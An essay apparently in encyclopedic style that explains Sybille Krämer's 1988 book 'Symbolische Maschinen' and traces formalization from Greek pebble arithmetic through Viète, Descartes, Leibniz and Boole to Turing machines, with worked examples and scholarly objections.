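# Sybille Krämer's "Symbolische Maschinen" (1988) and the history of formalization

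## What does Krämer mean by formalization and a symbolic machine?

*Symbolische Maschinen* (1988) is a book by the German philosopher Sybille Krämer on the history of formalization, the practice of describing a procedure so that people can carry it out by changing written signs according to rules, without regard to what the signs mean. Its subtitle, *Die Idee der Formalisierung in geschichtlichem Abriß*, translates as "the idea of formalization in historical outline". The Wissenschaftliche Buchgesellschaft published the 227-page book in Darmstadt. Krämer begins with school arithmetic rather than computers, asking readers to imagine a daughter half a year into school and to ask her what five plus three is. Krämer, born in 1951, completed her habilitation (the second thesis that German academics write to qualify for a professorship) at Düsseldorf in 1988. The habilitation is a separate work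 on early modern mathematics and rationalist theories of knowledge, and a shortened version appeared as *Berechenbare Vernunft* (1991). She was professor of theoretical philosophy at the Freie Universität Berlin from 1989 to 2018.

Krämer argues that people learned to act like computers long before anyone built one. On page 4 she calls this skill the "Computer in uns", the computer within us, and describes its history as the history of how we learned to behave as if we were machines when we operate with signs. (Wolfgang Ernst, a media theorist in Berlin, quotes the passage in his lecture notes, *Vorlesungen zu Schrift und Zahl*.) To understand this claim, we need to know what it means to operate with signs like a machine, which she defines on the first pages of the book.

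### The three conditions

Krämer defines a procedure as formal when it uses written signs (typographic), follows a fixed scheme (schematic), and never requires anyone to interpret a sign. "Typographic" and "schematic" are English labels for the first two conditions. Ernst's lecture notes include her German wording of the third, from page 2: in operations within a formal language we "keinen Bezug zu nehmen brauchen auf das, was ihre Zeichen bedeuten" (need make no reference to what its signs mean). Late in the book, on page 176, she relies almost entirely on this third condition. She writes, in a sentence quoted by Schleiffelder (2008) in *Was ist ein Computer?*, that the basic idea of formalization is to separate the manipulation of strings of symbols from their interpretation.

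Writing matters because written signs stay in place, so a person can return to one, compare it with its neighbour, cross it out and replace it. Adding in the head or aloud does not meet the condition because the intermediate results don't last. An abacus is harder to classify. On a strict reading it fails too, because the user moves beads and writes nothing, but on page 5 Krämer names counting stones alongside digits as a medium in which numbers can be separated from the things people count.

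Not every piece of writing will do. Braun (2017), in *Kulturtechnik Schrift*, a dissertation on the theory of writing that draws on Krämer's work, spells out the sum of 493,584 and 332,541 in German number words and then sets it out again in columns. The sentence in words is perfectly good writing, and it is almost useless for calculating. From the columns, anyone who can add single digits gets 826,125, with three carries on the way. Krämer herself drew a similar line in 1989, in a text quoted in *Semiotische Analyse*, a chapter of a Berlin dissertation: phonetic writing reproduces, typographic writing produces. (She later gave the layout on the page a much larger role, as in Krämer (2014), *Mathematizing power, formalization, and the diagrammatical mind or what does "computation" mean?*.)

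The signs also have to be distinct from one another. Braun takes this point from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who holds that a notation needs separate characters that a reader can tell apart. If a handwritten 1 might be a 7, the sum can't continue until someone interprets what the writer meant.

The second condition excludes steps that rely on insight, even good ones. Suppose someone adds 47 and 38 by moving three from the 38 to the 47 and then adding 50 and 35. This is sensible arithmetic, but no rule required it; they saw that moving three would help. The trick becomes schematic if they turn it into an instruction that covers every pair of numbers.

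A fixed scheme does not by itself satisfy the third condition. "Strike out every word that names an animal" is a written instruction with no exceptions, but nobody can follow it without knowing what the words mean. A person with no knowledge of the language could follow "Strike out every word of five letters" by counting letters.

### A machine that exists on paper

On page 2, Krämer adds that any process that meets the conditions can also run as the operation of what she calls a symbolic machine. This machine "existiert nur auf dem Papier" (exists only on paper) and is not a mechanical or electronic apparatus with a place in space and time. On page 3, she says that it only transforms strings of symbols. Wannhoff quotes both passages in *Das Denken notieren*, a Berlin seminar paper on diagrams and machines.

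A symbolic machine exists on paper as a calculus, which is a set of basic signs with rules for forming strings of them and turning one string into another. The term "calculus" covers far more here than the differential and integral calculus taught in school. A person carries out the steps with a pencil. The word "machine" mainly means that anyone who applies the same rules to the same string gets the same result.

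Krämer then claims, in italics on page 3, that a real machine can in principle carry out any procedure that one can represent as the operation of a symbolic machine. This claim concerns what engineers can build, whereas the first (from the three conditions to the paper machine) is close to a definition. The reasoning is easy to reconstruct. If no step calls for understanding, a device needs only to tell a handful of marks apart and replace them according to a list, and cogs or switches can do that.

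Both of her Berlin readers object to how neatly she separates paper from apparatus. Ernst points out that paper is also a material, with a surface and a format, and that a symbolic machine lacks reality as long as it stays merely symbolic. Wannhoff objects to the phrase "in principle", because the abstract machine that Alan Turing described in 1936 has an endless tape, which no real machine could have. Wannhoff's objection matters for theorems about what is computable at all, but it has little force against any calculation that ends, because such a calculation uses only a finite amount of tape. Ernst's objection is harder to answer, because even small sums rely partly on the columns on the page.

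### 47 and 38

Krämer returned to written arithmetic in a January 2025 essay on chatbots, *How should the generative power of Large Language Models (LLMs) be interpreted?* She writes that if people had written tables of the small sums, elementary arithmetic would amount to regular pattern production, and nobody would need to know anything about numbers to do it.

A clerk has to add 47 and 38 using a table with a hundred entries, one for each ordered pair of digits. Each entry gives a digit to write and, in some cases, a mark to carry. The clerk writes one string under the other, aligned on the right. Starting with the right-hand column, the clerk looks up each column's pair of digits, writes down the digit from the table, and puts any carry mark above the next column to the left. If a column already has a carry mark above it, the clerk looks up the digit just found together with that mark,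 and writes the digit from this second lookup instead. When no columns remain, the clerk writes any leftover carry mark at the far left.

We can replace the digits in both the strings and the table with marks picked at random: ● for 1, △ for 3, ◇ for 4, ○ for 5, □ for 7 and ★ for 8. The upper string becomes ◇□ and the lower one △★.

| Lookup | With digits | With arbitrary marks |
|---|---|---|
| Right column | 7 and 8: write 5, carry 1 | □ and ★: write ○, carry ● |
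| Left column | 4 and 3: gives 7 | ◇ and △: gives □ |
| Left column with carry | 7 and 1: write 8 | □ and ●: write ★ |
| Result | 85 | ★○ |

The clerk who works with the marks follows the same procedure as the other clerk, lookup for lookup. She may not know that she is adding rather than playing a game or decorating a border. Anyone who has the key can read her result, ★○, as 85.

Counting apples differs from written addition. To find the total of 47 apples and 38 apples, a person can combine the two heaps and touch each apple in turn while saying the next number word, 85 times in all. Each step concerns an apple. If one is half-rotten, whether it counts depends on what the counting is for. The work also grows with the size of the heap. Counting 4,700 and 3,800 apples takes 8,500 touches, while the written sum takes only two more columns.

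Pebbles and fingers are an intermediate step between apples and digits. Schleiffelder summarizes what Krämer says about them on pages 7 and 8. A counter who lays down one pebble for each apple no longer needs the apples at hand, but the heap still contains as many pebbles as there are apples. The number becomes really independent of the things counted only when number signs replace such heaps, because a sign like 8 does not consist of eight things.

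The sum with digits has an explanation, of course, which a patient teacher could write on the board:

(4 × 10 + 7) + (3 × 10 + 8) = (4 + 3) × 10 + (7 + 8) = 7 × 10 + 15 = 8 × 10 + 5

The carried 1 is a ten, so it moves left into the tens column, and regrouping the parts of a sum in this way does not change the total. Whoever drew up the table and the rule for carrying had to understand this, but the clerk doesn't have to. The clerk can know how to add without knowing why the method works, which Krämer considers normal for almost all use of technology. She also draws a social conclusion. Because the understanding has been built into a system of signs that schools can teach, a person who calculates is using knowledge that doesn't belong to any one individual.

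The separation changes how results are checked. An inspector can test the clerk's work without counting anything, by checking that each lookup agrees with the table. This is a test of correctness, and Krämer concludes that truth "becomes reducible to correctness". The idea was already in the 1988 book, in her account of the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz. According to Schleiffelder's summary of the pages around 101, proofs of truth reduce to proofs of correctness in both calculation and logical inference.

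"Reducible" needs a qualification, though, because correctness stands in for truth only once somebody has settled what the signs mean and made sure that the table suits that meaning. Suppose the table's entry for 7 and 8 is changed to "write 6 and carry 1". A clerk who follows it faithfully to add 47 and 38 will report 86, and the inspector will find nothing wrong. The answer is false in ordinary decimal notation. But the altered entry is right for base-nine numerals, where 47 stands for forty-three, 38 for thirty-five and 86 for seventy-eight. The same strings and lookups therefore yield a falsehood on one reading and a truth on the other. The clerk has no means of telling which, because the procedure can be followed without considering what the signs mean or whether the table suits that meaning.

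### Meaning before and after

Krämer's definition is compatible with all this, because it is weaker than it sounds. On page 2 she claims only that we need not refer to what the signs mean, so they can still have a meaning. A shopkeeper who adds 47 and 38 on paper has two prices in mind before she starts, and she asks for 85 when she finishes. In the later essay, Krämer states explicitly that the calculation can do without interpretation "at least for a specific period", and that the activity gets its economic or scientific sense from the handling of numbers.

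Clasen (2007), in *Riskante Kalküle*, a Hamburg dissertation in computer science, credits Krämer with introducing the concept of the symbolic machine but finds it problematic. Clasen, who had spent years on large software projects, insists that the calculi of computing always have meaning, and that a purely syntactic computer would be a useless box using up electricity. This is surely right about computers at work, and it is a fair warning against concluding from the clerk's ignorance that meaning plays no part. It is a weaker objection to the 1988 definition, which is about the steps between input and result, because a computer takes those steps in the same way whether or not anybody cares about the outcome.

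The definition covers only one kind of thinking and does not turn all thinking into calculation. On page 102, in a passage that Schleiffelder quotes, Krämer describes formal thinking as resting on the possibility of replacing operations on thoughts with operations on patterns of signs, whose rules refer only to the structure of the patterns. The shopkeeper must still decide, without help from the table, whether to add the two prices or subtract one from the other. The phrase about the computer within us is similarly limited, because we only behave *as if* we were a machine, and we do so when we operate with signs.

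Krämer also writes on page 4 that formally describable worlds, such as a table of digits, have no history, and she builds the rest of the book on this point. Seven and eight give five and carry one in every century. But the skill people needed to construct such worlds does have a history, which she finds exciting. Somebody had to come up with digits that line up in columns, and people used to reckoning with stones had to learn to trust them.

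## How did calculation with written signs develop from antiquity to Descartes?

Krämer's history begins with the Greeks, who calculated with pebbles. Krämer's later book *Berechenbare Vernunft* (1991), which covers much of the same ground as *Symbolische Maschinen* up to Leibniz, gives the Greeks about eighty pages.

### Pebbles and diagonals

In the fifth century BC, the followers of Pythagoras laid out numbers as patterns of pebbles. Nine pebbles make a square with three on each side. An L-shaped border of seven more turns this into a square of sixteen, and the next border needs nine. The pattern shows that adding the odd numbers in order from 1 always gives a square: 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. The pebbles that represent sixteen are themselves sixteen things, and in the 1991 book Krämer calls this a magical identity of the symbol and the thing symbolized.

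The attempt to represent lengths with pebbles failed at the diagonal of a square, because no unit, however small, fits a whole number of times into both the diagonal and the side. Suppose that some unit fits exactly *a* times into the diagonal and *b* times into the side, and that we have cancelled any factor *a* and *b* share. By Pythagoras's theorem, *a*² = 2*b*². So *a*² is even, which makes *a* even, and we can write it as 2*c*. Then 4*c*² = 2*b*², or *b*² = 2*c*², so *b* is even too. But then *a* and *b* share the factor 2, which contradicts our assumption that we had cancelled all shared factors.

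Nobody can see this in a drawing. On a square in the sand, a fine enough ruler will measure both lines as closely as the eye can tell. The proof is about a square that no one can draw, and the one in the sand only stands for it. Krämer calls this gap between sign and object the symbolic difference, and she credits Plato with its philosophical justification. (In the *Republic*, Socrates remarks that geometers draw figures but reason about the square itself.)

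The Greeks had signs that differed from their objects. In the 1991 book, Krämer asks whether they also used those signs formally, and discusses the term "geometrical algebra". Historians coined it for theorems like one in Euclid's *Elements*: if you cut a line in two, the square on the whole line equals the squares on the two parts plus two rectangles. In modern letters this is (*a* + *b*)² = *a*² + 2*ab* + *b*², which can make it look as if Euclid was doing algebra with pictures.

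Stenlund (2015), in *On the Origin of Symbolic Mathematics and Its Significance for Wittgenstein's Thought*, argues against this reading, following the historians Jacob Klein and Sabetai Unguru. For the Greeks, a number was always a definite number of things. Euclid's proof that there is always another prime starts with three primes, A, B and C, drawn as line segments. He takes the least number that all three divide, adds a unit, and shows that any prime dividing the result must be a new one. (For example, 3, 5 and 7 give 105, and adding one gives 106, which is 2 × 53.) The reader has to see that the same argument works for any number of primes. Euclid had no letter *n* for "as many as you like" and no sign for adding one.

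His notation did contain the beginnings of a rule for signs, as Rodin points out in *Doing and Showing* (2011). If the lines AB and BC lie end to end, their sum is AC, so one can add them on paper by striking out the repeated B. But if C lies between A and B, with AB five units long and BC two, striking out the B gives AC, which is three units long, while the sum is seven. You have to look at the figure to know whether the rule applies.

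Krämer (1996), in *Mind, Symbolism, Formalism*, calls the dominant Greek practice "ontological symbolism", in which a symbol refers to an object that exists independently of it, and whoever operates with the symbol is really operating with the object. She argues that under this assumption nobody could even think of rules for signs that ignore what the signs stand for. In "operative symbolism", people set up the signs and the rules for changing them first, and the interpretation is a separate matter. She describes both as idealized categories, so a single mathematician can belong partly to each, and several do.

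### From the board to the page

The decimal numerals came from India. According to Barth (2023), in *Die Kunst des Zählens*, mathematicians in Baghdad knew them from the second half of the eighth century, and they reached Europe in the twelfth. Europeans learned them partly from Latin versions of a treatise by al-Khwarizmi, a ninth-century scholar in Baghdad whose name gave us the word "algorithm". Written calculation took about three hundred more years to become standard. Until then, and for some time afterwards, Europeans added up bills with counters on a board.

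A simple counting board has one line for ones, one for tens, and so on. To add 47 and 38, the reckoner lays four counters on the tens line and seven on the ones line, then adds three to the tens and eight to the ones. The ones line now has fifteen counters, so the reckoner replaces ten of them with one counter on the tens line. This leaves eight tens and five ones, or 85.

In the 1991 book, Krämer classifies reckoning on a counting board as a non-formal technique and written reckoning as the use of a "syntactic machine". One of her reasons, her point about pebbles in *Symbolische Maschinen*, is that eight counters are still eight objects. Her example there, in a passage quoted in *Vorlesungen zu Schrift und Zahl*, is the change from the board to figures. She gives another reason in the 1996 article: with the ten decimal numerals, we can both write any whole number and calculate with what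 we have written. People who used a board usually calculated with counters and recorded the result in Roman numerals, which are poorly suited to calculation.

These are real differences, but they have less to do with meaning than Krämer's classification suggests. A person can follow the rule "When ten counters lie on a line, remove them and lay one on the next line up" without knowing what the counters stand for. The counting board therefore meets the requirement that calculation work without interpretation and, like the abacus, fails only the requirement of writing. People were already calculating without interpreting each step before they calculated on paper. Adam Ries, who wrote popular arithmetic textbooks in the sixteenth century, taught the board before written figures because he found that his pupils then managed the figures with little trouble.

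In *Culture, Technology, Cultural Techniques* (2013, first published in German in 2003), Krämer and the art historian Horst Bredekamp emphasize how many people gained from the change. Calculation had been a privilege of clerics and scholars, and it became a skill for merchants and schoolchildren, who didn't need to know the answer to "What is a zero?"

### Calculating with nothing

Zero is Krämer's best example of a sign that people used before they understood it. A counting board shows 407 by leaving the tens line empty, but on paper the empty place needs a mark to distinguish 407 from 47. This mark takes part in calculation like any other digit, so the addition table needs an entry for 0 + 7. In her 2025 essay, Krämer writes that people calculated with zero for centuries before George Boole's nineteenth-century idea of an empty set gave the sign a suitable interpretation.

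The work of the Indian astronomer Brahmagupta makes this claim harder to accept as it stands. In the *Brāhmasphuṭasiddhānta*, which he finished in 628, he gave rules for calculating with zero and with positive and negative numbers, which he called fortunes and debts. A fortune and an equal debt add up to zero, so a merchant who owns seven coins and owes seven knows what the zero in his accounts means. Zero therefore had a good interpretation twelve hundred years before Boole.

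Yet Brahmagupta also gave rules for division. According to him, zero divided by zero is zero, and any other number divided by zero is a fraction with zero as its denominator. Thinking of numbers as fortunes and debts does not help here, because sharing seven coins among no people has no clear meaning. Mathematicians today leave both expressions undefined. If 0 ÷ 0 is the number that gives 0 when multiplied by 0, then it could be 5 as easily as 0. Brahmagupta was using the signs where their meaning could no longer guide him. Krämer has this kind of calculation in mind, although in this case it went wrong.

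Krämer's claim is true of the people who use zero, but too strong for its history. A schoolchild can add 407 and 38 without any idea of what zero is, but a workable idea was available all along. Boole supplied an interpretation in logic, and Krämer's own wording, "numerical-logical", allows for the older idea.

### What a letter adds

In ordinary written arithmetic the rules are general, but every calculation is about particular numbers. François Viète, a French lawyer and mathematician, changed this in 1591 by using letters for the known quantities as well as for the unknown ones, with vowels for the unknowns and consonants for the knowns. Krämer and Bredekamp describe this as a transfer of calculation from numbers to letters, which let people write down the rules of algebra themselves. Take one of the equations that he treated, in modern notation:

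A² + 2BA = Z

A is unknown, and B and Z are known. Adding B² to both sides turns the left side into a square:

A² + 2BA + B² = B² + Z

(A + B)² = B² + Z

A = √(B² + Z) − B

If B is 3 and Z is 16, then A = √25 − 3 = 2. To check, 4 + 12 = 16.

Al-Khwarizmi could already solve such problems. His most famous example, which he stated in words, is to find a square that makes 39 when ten of its roots are added to it. He tells the reader to halve the ten, multiply the 5 by itself, add the 25 to the 39, take the root of 64, and subtract the 5. The root is 3, and Viète's formula gives the same answer with B = 5 and Z = 39. Al-Khwarizmi's recipe also works for other numbers, so a general method existed before Viète.

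Once al-Khwarizmi's reader has added 25 and 39, only 64 is left, and the original numbers can't be recovered from it. In Viète's formula, B and Z are still there at the end, so we can see that, for whole B and Z, A is a whole number only if B² + Z is a perfect square. We can also solve for the Z that produces a given A, or substitute the whole expression into another equation. The derivation, four lines of signs, is also a proof for every case. Viète thus made the solution of whole classes of problems formal, whereas before him only the calculation of single cases had been formal.

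Historians disagree about whether symbolic algebra was new in sixteenth-century Europe. *The Emergence of Symbolic Algebra as a Shift in Predominant Models* places the change there and describes all earlier algebra as rhetorical, meaning done in words. But Høyrup (2015), in *Embedding another case of stumbling progress*, recalls that the nineteenth-century historian Nesselmann thought Indian mathematicians had reached symbolic algebra many centuries before the Europeans. Krämer mentions India for its numerals. If Nesselmann was right, her account of the path from numerals to algebra is missing an earlier case of symbolic algebra outside Europe.

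### Viète's squares were still squares

Viète wrote the Z in the equation above as "Z planum", plane Z, because he held that one can only compare quantities of the same kind. A² is a square and 2BA is a pair of rectangles, so Z has to be an area as well. An equation like A² + A = 6, taken as it stands, would add an area to a length.

With B = 3 and Z = 16, we can draw what Viète meant. A square with side 2 has an area of 4. Adding a 2 by 3 rectangle along each of two adjoining sides brings the total to 16. The shape lacks one corner, a 3 by 3 square. Adding those 9 makes a full square of 25, with side 5. "Completing the square" describes this step literally, and the missing corner would have been familiar to anyone who had laid borders of pebbles. The figure also explains why the formula omits the second solution, −8. It solves the equation, since 64 − 48 = 16, but no square has a side of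 −8, and Viète accepted only positive solutions.

Viète required all terms in an equation to have the same dimension. His reason was geometrical, but one can check the requirement without any geometry by giving each letter a label for its dimension, adding up the labels in each term, and seeing whether the totals agree. Viète himself used powers as high as the ninth, which cannot be drawn. These points give a fairly good reply to the objection that the requirement still tied the signs to their geometrical meaning.

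### A length times a length

René Descartes removed the problem in his *Géométrie* of 1637 by choosing a length and calling it 1. To multiply two lengths *a* and *b*, he drew two lines from a point. From that point he marked off the unit and *a* on the first line, and *b* on the second. He joined the end of the unit to the end of *b*, then drew a parallel to this line through the end of *a*. The parallel cuts the second line at a distance *c* from the starting point. The two triangles are similar, so *c* is to *b* as *a* is to 1, and therefore *c* = *ab*.

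Viète treated the product of 2 and 3 as a rectangle, while Descartes treated it as a line of length 6. Descartes could therefore multiply four or five lengths together and still get a length. Every term of an equation was now a length, so A² + A = 6 no longer meant adding an area to a length. However, the product depends on the chosen unit. With a unit of one centimetre, 2 cm times 3 cm is 6 cm, but with a unit of two centimetres, the same construction gives 3 cm.

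Descartes could then translate in both directions between figures and equations. A circle of radius 5 around a fixed point becomes *x*² + *y*² = 25, and a certain straight line becomes *y* = *x* + 1. To find where they meet, we put the second equation into the first and simplify to *x*² + *x* = 12. Viète's formula, with B = ½ and Z = 12, gives *x* = 3, so the line and the circle meet at the point (3, 4). We have located a point in a figure without looking at one. In the 2025 essay, Krämer credits Descartes with healing the split between arithmetic and geometry that the diagonal of the square had caused. (She also credits him with the coordinate system and its four quadrants, which is generous. He measured from a reference line that he chose to suit the problem, and later mathematicians added the fixed pair of axes.)

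Macbeth (2004) examines the view that Descartes had only to improve Viète's symbolism, drop the last remnants of the ancient idea of geometrical and arithmetical objects, and apply the result to curves. On Krämer's terms, this view understates the importance of dropping the ancient idea of objects, because that idea is exactly what separates ontological from operative symbolism.

### Did the content matter as much as the form?

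Rodin thinks that accounts of this kind neglect the content of symbolic algebra, which he argues has been at least as important as its form throughout its history. In his view, Descartes introduced the unit segment to give multiplication a clear meaning rather than to free it from meaning. He wanted a construction that readers could follow by eye, in place of four-dimensional products that nobody could imagine. Algebra became powerful because people could interpret the same equations in both arithmetic and geometry, and found new ideas by going back and forth between them.

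In the example of the line and the circle, the equation *x*² + *x* = 12 has a second solution, −4. Viète would have discarded it, and Descartes called such roots "false". But a line that enters a circle must also leave it, and this one does so at (−4, −3). The figure gives us a reason to take the negative root seriously, one we could not have found by manipulating the signs.

Rodin also provides the best evidence for the opposing view. Antoine Arnauld, a seventeenth-century French theologian and logician, asked how far someone who covers 24 leagues in 8 hours would get in 10. He multiplied 10 hours by 24 leagues to get 240 "hour-leagues", then divided by 8 hours to get 30 leagues. Arnauld knew that hour-leagues do not exist. He called the product a mental fiction and said the same of multiplying one surface by another. He considered Descartes's lines quite foreign to the proofs, because the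 calculation was reliable without them.

Krämer can answer Rodin that Arnauld's calculation meets her definition, which allows the signs to have a meaning before and after the steps. She can also point out that Rodin's argument depends on hers, because if we can read one equation as being about numbers and then about lines, the rules for changing it can't belong to either. In her 2014 essay, Krämer herself says that formalization has something to do with the senses, and she names Descartes as a pioneer of using two-dimensional space as an instrument of thought.

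This seems to me the right answer for the definition, but it doesn't justify everything in her history. The main part of the 1991 book is titled "Die Verdrängung des ontologischen Symbolismus durch den operativen Symbolismus in der Neuzeit" (the displacement of ontological by operative symbolism in the modern era). "Displacement" is too strong for Viète, who kept his planes and solids, and for Descartes, who took care to represent his products as lines.

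Operative symbolism also has a bolder side, and Rodin and Krämer draw opposite lessons about it from complex numbers. In *Poznanie symboliczne u Leibniza*, the Polish translation of a 1992 article, Krämer (2024) attributes to Leibniz the view that symbols don't simply depict the objects of knowledge but produce them. She and Bredekamp make a similar claim of their own about zero and imaginary numbers. For example, with B = 1 and Z = −2, Viète's formula yields A = √(−1) − 1. This expression corresponds to no length, and to no number that Viète would have recognized. Yet it obeys the rules, and around 1800 mathematicians found a way to interpret such expressions as points in a plane. Krämer emphasizes that the expression came before the interpretation. Rodin, who also mentions complex numbers, sees a new concept that algebra prompted people to develop, and so a gain in content.

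The order of events favours Krämer's view, since people calculated with these expressions long before they had a picture of them. But it only shows that we came to know the numbers through the signs. A Platonist could accept every date and still deny that the signs created the numbers.

Descartes would probably have resisted the bolder claim. In Krämer's account, he was one of the people who did most to make blind calculation possible. But she notes in the 1996 article that in his early *Regulae*, a set of rules for directing the mind, he maintained that anyone who operates with symbols in thought must remain aware of the objects throughout. She names Leibniz as the one who gave up this demand.

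## Does a continuous line run from Leibniz to the Turing machine?

In an essay of 1684, Leibniz described "blind or symbolic" thinking, which uses signs in place of ideas. Krämer explains in her 1992 article that people use these signs as tools rather than to communicate, and do so without interpreting them.

Viète and Descartes had already worked with letters in this way, but Leibniz asked what all such procedures have in common. He defined a calculus as producing relations by transforming formulas according to prescribed laws, in a note cited in Peckhaus's *Logik, Mathesis universalis und allgemeine Wissenschaft* (1997), a history of how nineteenth-century logicians rediscovered Leibniz. This definition doesn't depend on numbers, and in 1678 he wrote to his friend Tschirnhaus that operating with characters has a place in every kind of reasoning, not only reasoning about quantities. This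 general idea of a calculus is the main reason he is central to Krämer's history. His differential calculus is an instance of it. As Krämer and Bredekamp point out, one can calculate correctly with infinitely small quantities without settling whether they exist.

### A notation for every subject

Leibniz's plan had two main parts, a universal notation (*characteristica universalis*) and a calculus of reasoning (*calculus ratiocinator*) that would operate on it. Universal notations were in fashion. Meier-Oeser (1993), in *Die Entlastung von der Mühsamkeit des Denkens*, traces them back to the Englishman Timothy Bright, who in 1588 offered a shorthand with signs for whole words, so that nations with different languages could read the same text. George Dalgarno (1661) and John Wilkins (1668) later sorted everything into basic kinds, seventeen for Dalgarno and forty for Wilkins, and made the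 sign for each thing by adding marks to the sign for its kind. A reader could tell from the sign what kind of thing it stood for, but could learn nothing from it that the inventor had not put there.

Leibniz wanted signs that would do for all subjects what the signs of algebra do for magnitudes, and so lead to new knowledge. He considered communication between nations the least of their benefits. He wrote that all our reasoning is nothing but connecting and substituting characters. With the right characters, truth would appear on the page as if a machine had printed it, and a false inference would be as easy to spot as a mistake in grammar. He made exceptions for the mysteries of religion, which he thought could not be analysed, and for matters of fact, which still required experience, although one could at least use the calculus to work out how probable a conjecture was.

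Descartes had seen the difficulty in 1629, when he wrote that inventing such a language depends on having the true philosophy. People have to analyse the concepts before they can calculate with them.

### If animal is 2 and rational is 3

In April 1679 Leibniz tried to turn this analysis into arithmetic. Each simple concept gets a prime number, and a compound concept gets the product of its parts' numbers. If "animal" is 2 and "rational" is 3, then "man", the rational animal, is 2 × 3 = 6. The statement "all men are animals" is true because 6 can be divided by 2 without remainder. If "musical" is 7, "all men are musical" is false because 7 does not divide 6.

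The scheme fails for statements with "some" and "no". Suppose that "lifeless" has the number 5. We can still multiply 6, the number of a rational animal, by 5 to get 30, the number of a lifeless rational animal. Any two numbers have a product, so the arithmetic cannot show that two concepts exclude each other.

Leibniz therefore gave each concept a pair of numbers, one for the features it includes and one for those it excludes. The two numbers in a pair may not share a factor. With invented values, his rules work like this:

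| Concept | Includes | Excludes | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | animal (2), rational (3) | lifeless (5) | 6, 5 |
| Animal | animal (2) | lifeless (5) | 2, 5 |
| Musician | musical (7) | lifeless (5) | 7, 5 |
| Stone | lifeless (5) | animal (2) | 5, 2 |

For "all men are animals" to be true, 2 must now divide 6 and 5 must divide 5. For "some men are stones", we compare what each concept includes with what the other excludes. The concept "stone" includes 5 and the concept "man" excludes 5, so the statement is false and "no men are stones" is true. "Some men are musicians" is true because 7 and 5 have no common factor, and neither do 6 and 5.

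The logician Jan Łukasiewicz later found that the revised scheme correctly reproduces Aristotle's theory of the syllogism. But the scheme counts "Some men are musicians" as true merely because the two concepts are compatible, whether or not any man is a musician. It also cannot express statements about relations, such as "Anna is taller than Ben". Peckhaus reports the philosopher Christian Thiel's suggestion that Leibniz dropped the scheme partly because he had become interested in inferences of this wider kind.

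### One calculus, several readings

Leibniz's later calculi use letters. One of them, from around 1690, has two axioms:

B ⊕ N = N ⊕ B

A ⊕ A = A

The sign ⊕ means roughly "taken together with", and "B is in L" means that B ⊕ N = L for some N. Leibniz proves, for example, that if B is in L, then A ⊕ B is in A ⊕ L. We can see why by putting B ⊕ N in place of L. Then A ⊕ L is A ⊕ B ⊕ N, which is A ⊕ B with something added. (The proof also assumes that grouping makes no difference.)

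He illustrates the theorem with pieces of a line. If one piece lies within another, it still does after we join the same third piece to both. The letters can also stand for concepts: if "animal" is in "man", then "musical animal" is in "musical man". We can add a reading in arithmetic, where ⊕ means taking the least common multiple and "is in" means "divides". Since 2 divides 6, the least common multiple of 7 and 2, which is 14, divides that of 7 and 6, which is 42.

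The proof does not refer to lines, concepts or numbers. Thiel holds that Leibniz set up the calculus solely to allow these different readings, and Peckhaus agrees with Krämer that its construction comes before its interpretation. The calculus supports her argument more strongly than anything in Viète or Descartes, because Leibniz's letters stand for whatever obeys the rules and are not tied to magnitudes from the start, as Viète's were.

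### How logic became an algebra

The English mathematician George Boole arrived at the second axiom by himself. In his *Laws of Thought* (1854), a letter picks out a class. If *x* picks out white things and *y* picks out sheep, *xy* picks out white sheep. Picking out the white things twice makes no difference, so *xx* = *x*. Boole writes 1 for the universe and 0 for nothing, and calculates:

*x* = *x*²

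*x* − *x*² = 0

*x*(1 − *x*) = 0

Since 1 − *x* stands for everything that is not white, the last line means that nothing is both white and not white. Boole derived the principle of contradiction, which philosophers treated as an axiom, using school algebra.

Peckhaus leaves Krämer out of his survey of works that combine the histories of logic and mathematics, but he criticises *Symbolische Maschinen* by name for its account of Boole. Krämer calls Boole's system a restricted form of numerical algebra (p. 128) and writes that logic took over the methods of calculation that abstract algebra had made available (p. 131). Peckhaus objects that Boole denied that mathematics is essentially about number and quantity. Boole had taken his signs from the "calculus of operations", an algebra that British mathematicians had already detached from arithmetic. On this view, the algebraists recognised that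 logic has an algebraic structure, rather than supplying it with a technique.

Krämer's first description has some basis, because 0 and 1 are the only numbers that satisfy *x*² = *x*, as Boole noted. But she could gladly accept the correction, since an algebra already independent of number suits her "operative symbolism" better than a restricted arithmetic does. Another of Peckhaus's findings is harder to reconcile with her account. Boole justified the basic laws by describing what the mind does when it selects a class, rather than setting up formulas first and interpreting them afterwards. He later planned a book on logic for the general public in which mathematics would appear only in the notes.

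Gottlob Frege, a mathematician in Jena, thought that Boole had provided only a technique for solving logical problems. In his *Begriffsschrift* (1879), he wanted to express the content of statements and the rules of inference in one notation, which he saw as a step towards Leibniz's plan. His later system contained a contradiction. David Hilbert in Göttingen then studied the calculi themselves. In a 1928 textbook, he and Wilhelm Ackermann asked whether the rules of logic suffice to derive every universally valid formula, and whether a procedure could determine the validity of any given formula.

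According to Peckhaus, "formal" changed its meaning over these decades. It had meant leaving open what the letters in an argument stand for, but came to mean following fixed rules for signs and disregarding every possible interpretation, with the meanings supplied separately. Krämer finds the later attitude in Leibniz, and by 1928 it was ordinary practice among logicians.

### Three plus two on a tape

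You can prove that a procedure exists by presenting one, but proving that none exists requires a definition of "procedure". Siefkes (2004), in *Rechnen mit Zahlen oder Rechnen mit Buchstaben*, describes how several logicians worked out such definitions in the 1930s. Alan Turing's 1936 definition uses a machine that reads a tape one square at a time. A finite table determines what the machine writes on the square, which way it moves and which state it enters next.

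To add 3 and 2, we write the numbers as strokes with a plus sign between them: |||+||. The machine starts in state A on the first stroke.

| State | Sign read | Write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stroke | stroke | right | A |
| A | plus | stroke | right | B |
| B | stroke | stroke | right | B |
| B | blank | blank | left | C |
| C | stroke | blank | none | stop |

In state A the machine passes over three strokes, reaches the plus sign and turns it into a stroke. The tape now has six strokes, one too many. In state B the machine runs on to the first blank square and steps back, and in state C it erases the last stroke. After eight steps it stops, with five strokes on the tape.

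There is one stroke for each thing counted, as with the Pythagoreans' pebbles. The procedure is still formal because of its table, so a formal procedure doesn't need digits.

The table is finite, so we can encode it on a tape as a string of signs like any other. Turing described a universal machine that reads such a tape. It finds the row for the current state and sign, goes to the part of the tape with the strokes, makes the change, notes the new state and returns to the table. Given our five rows and |||+||, it will add 3 and 2, and with a different table it will do something else.

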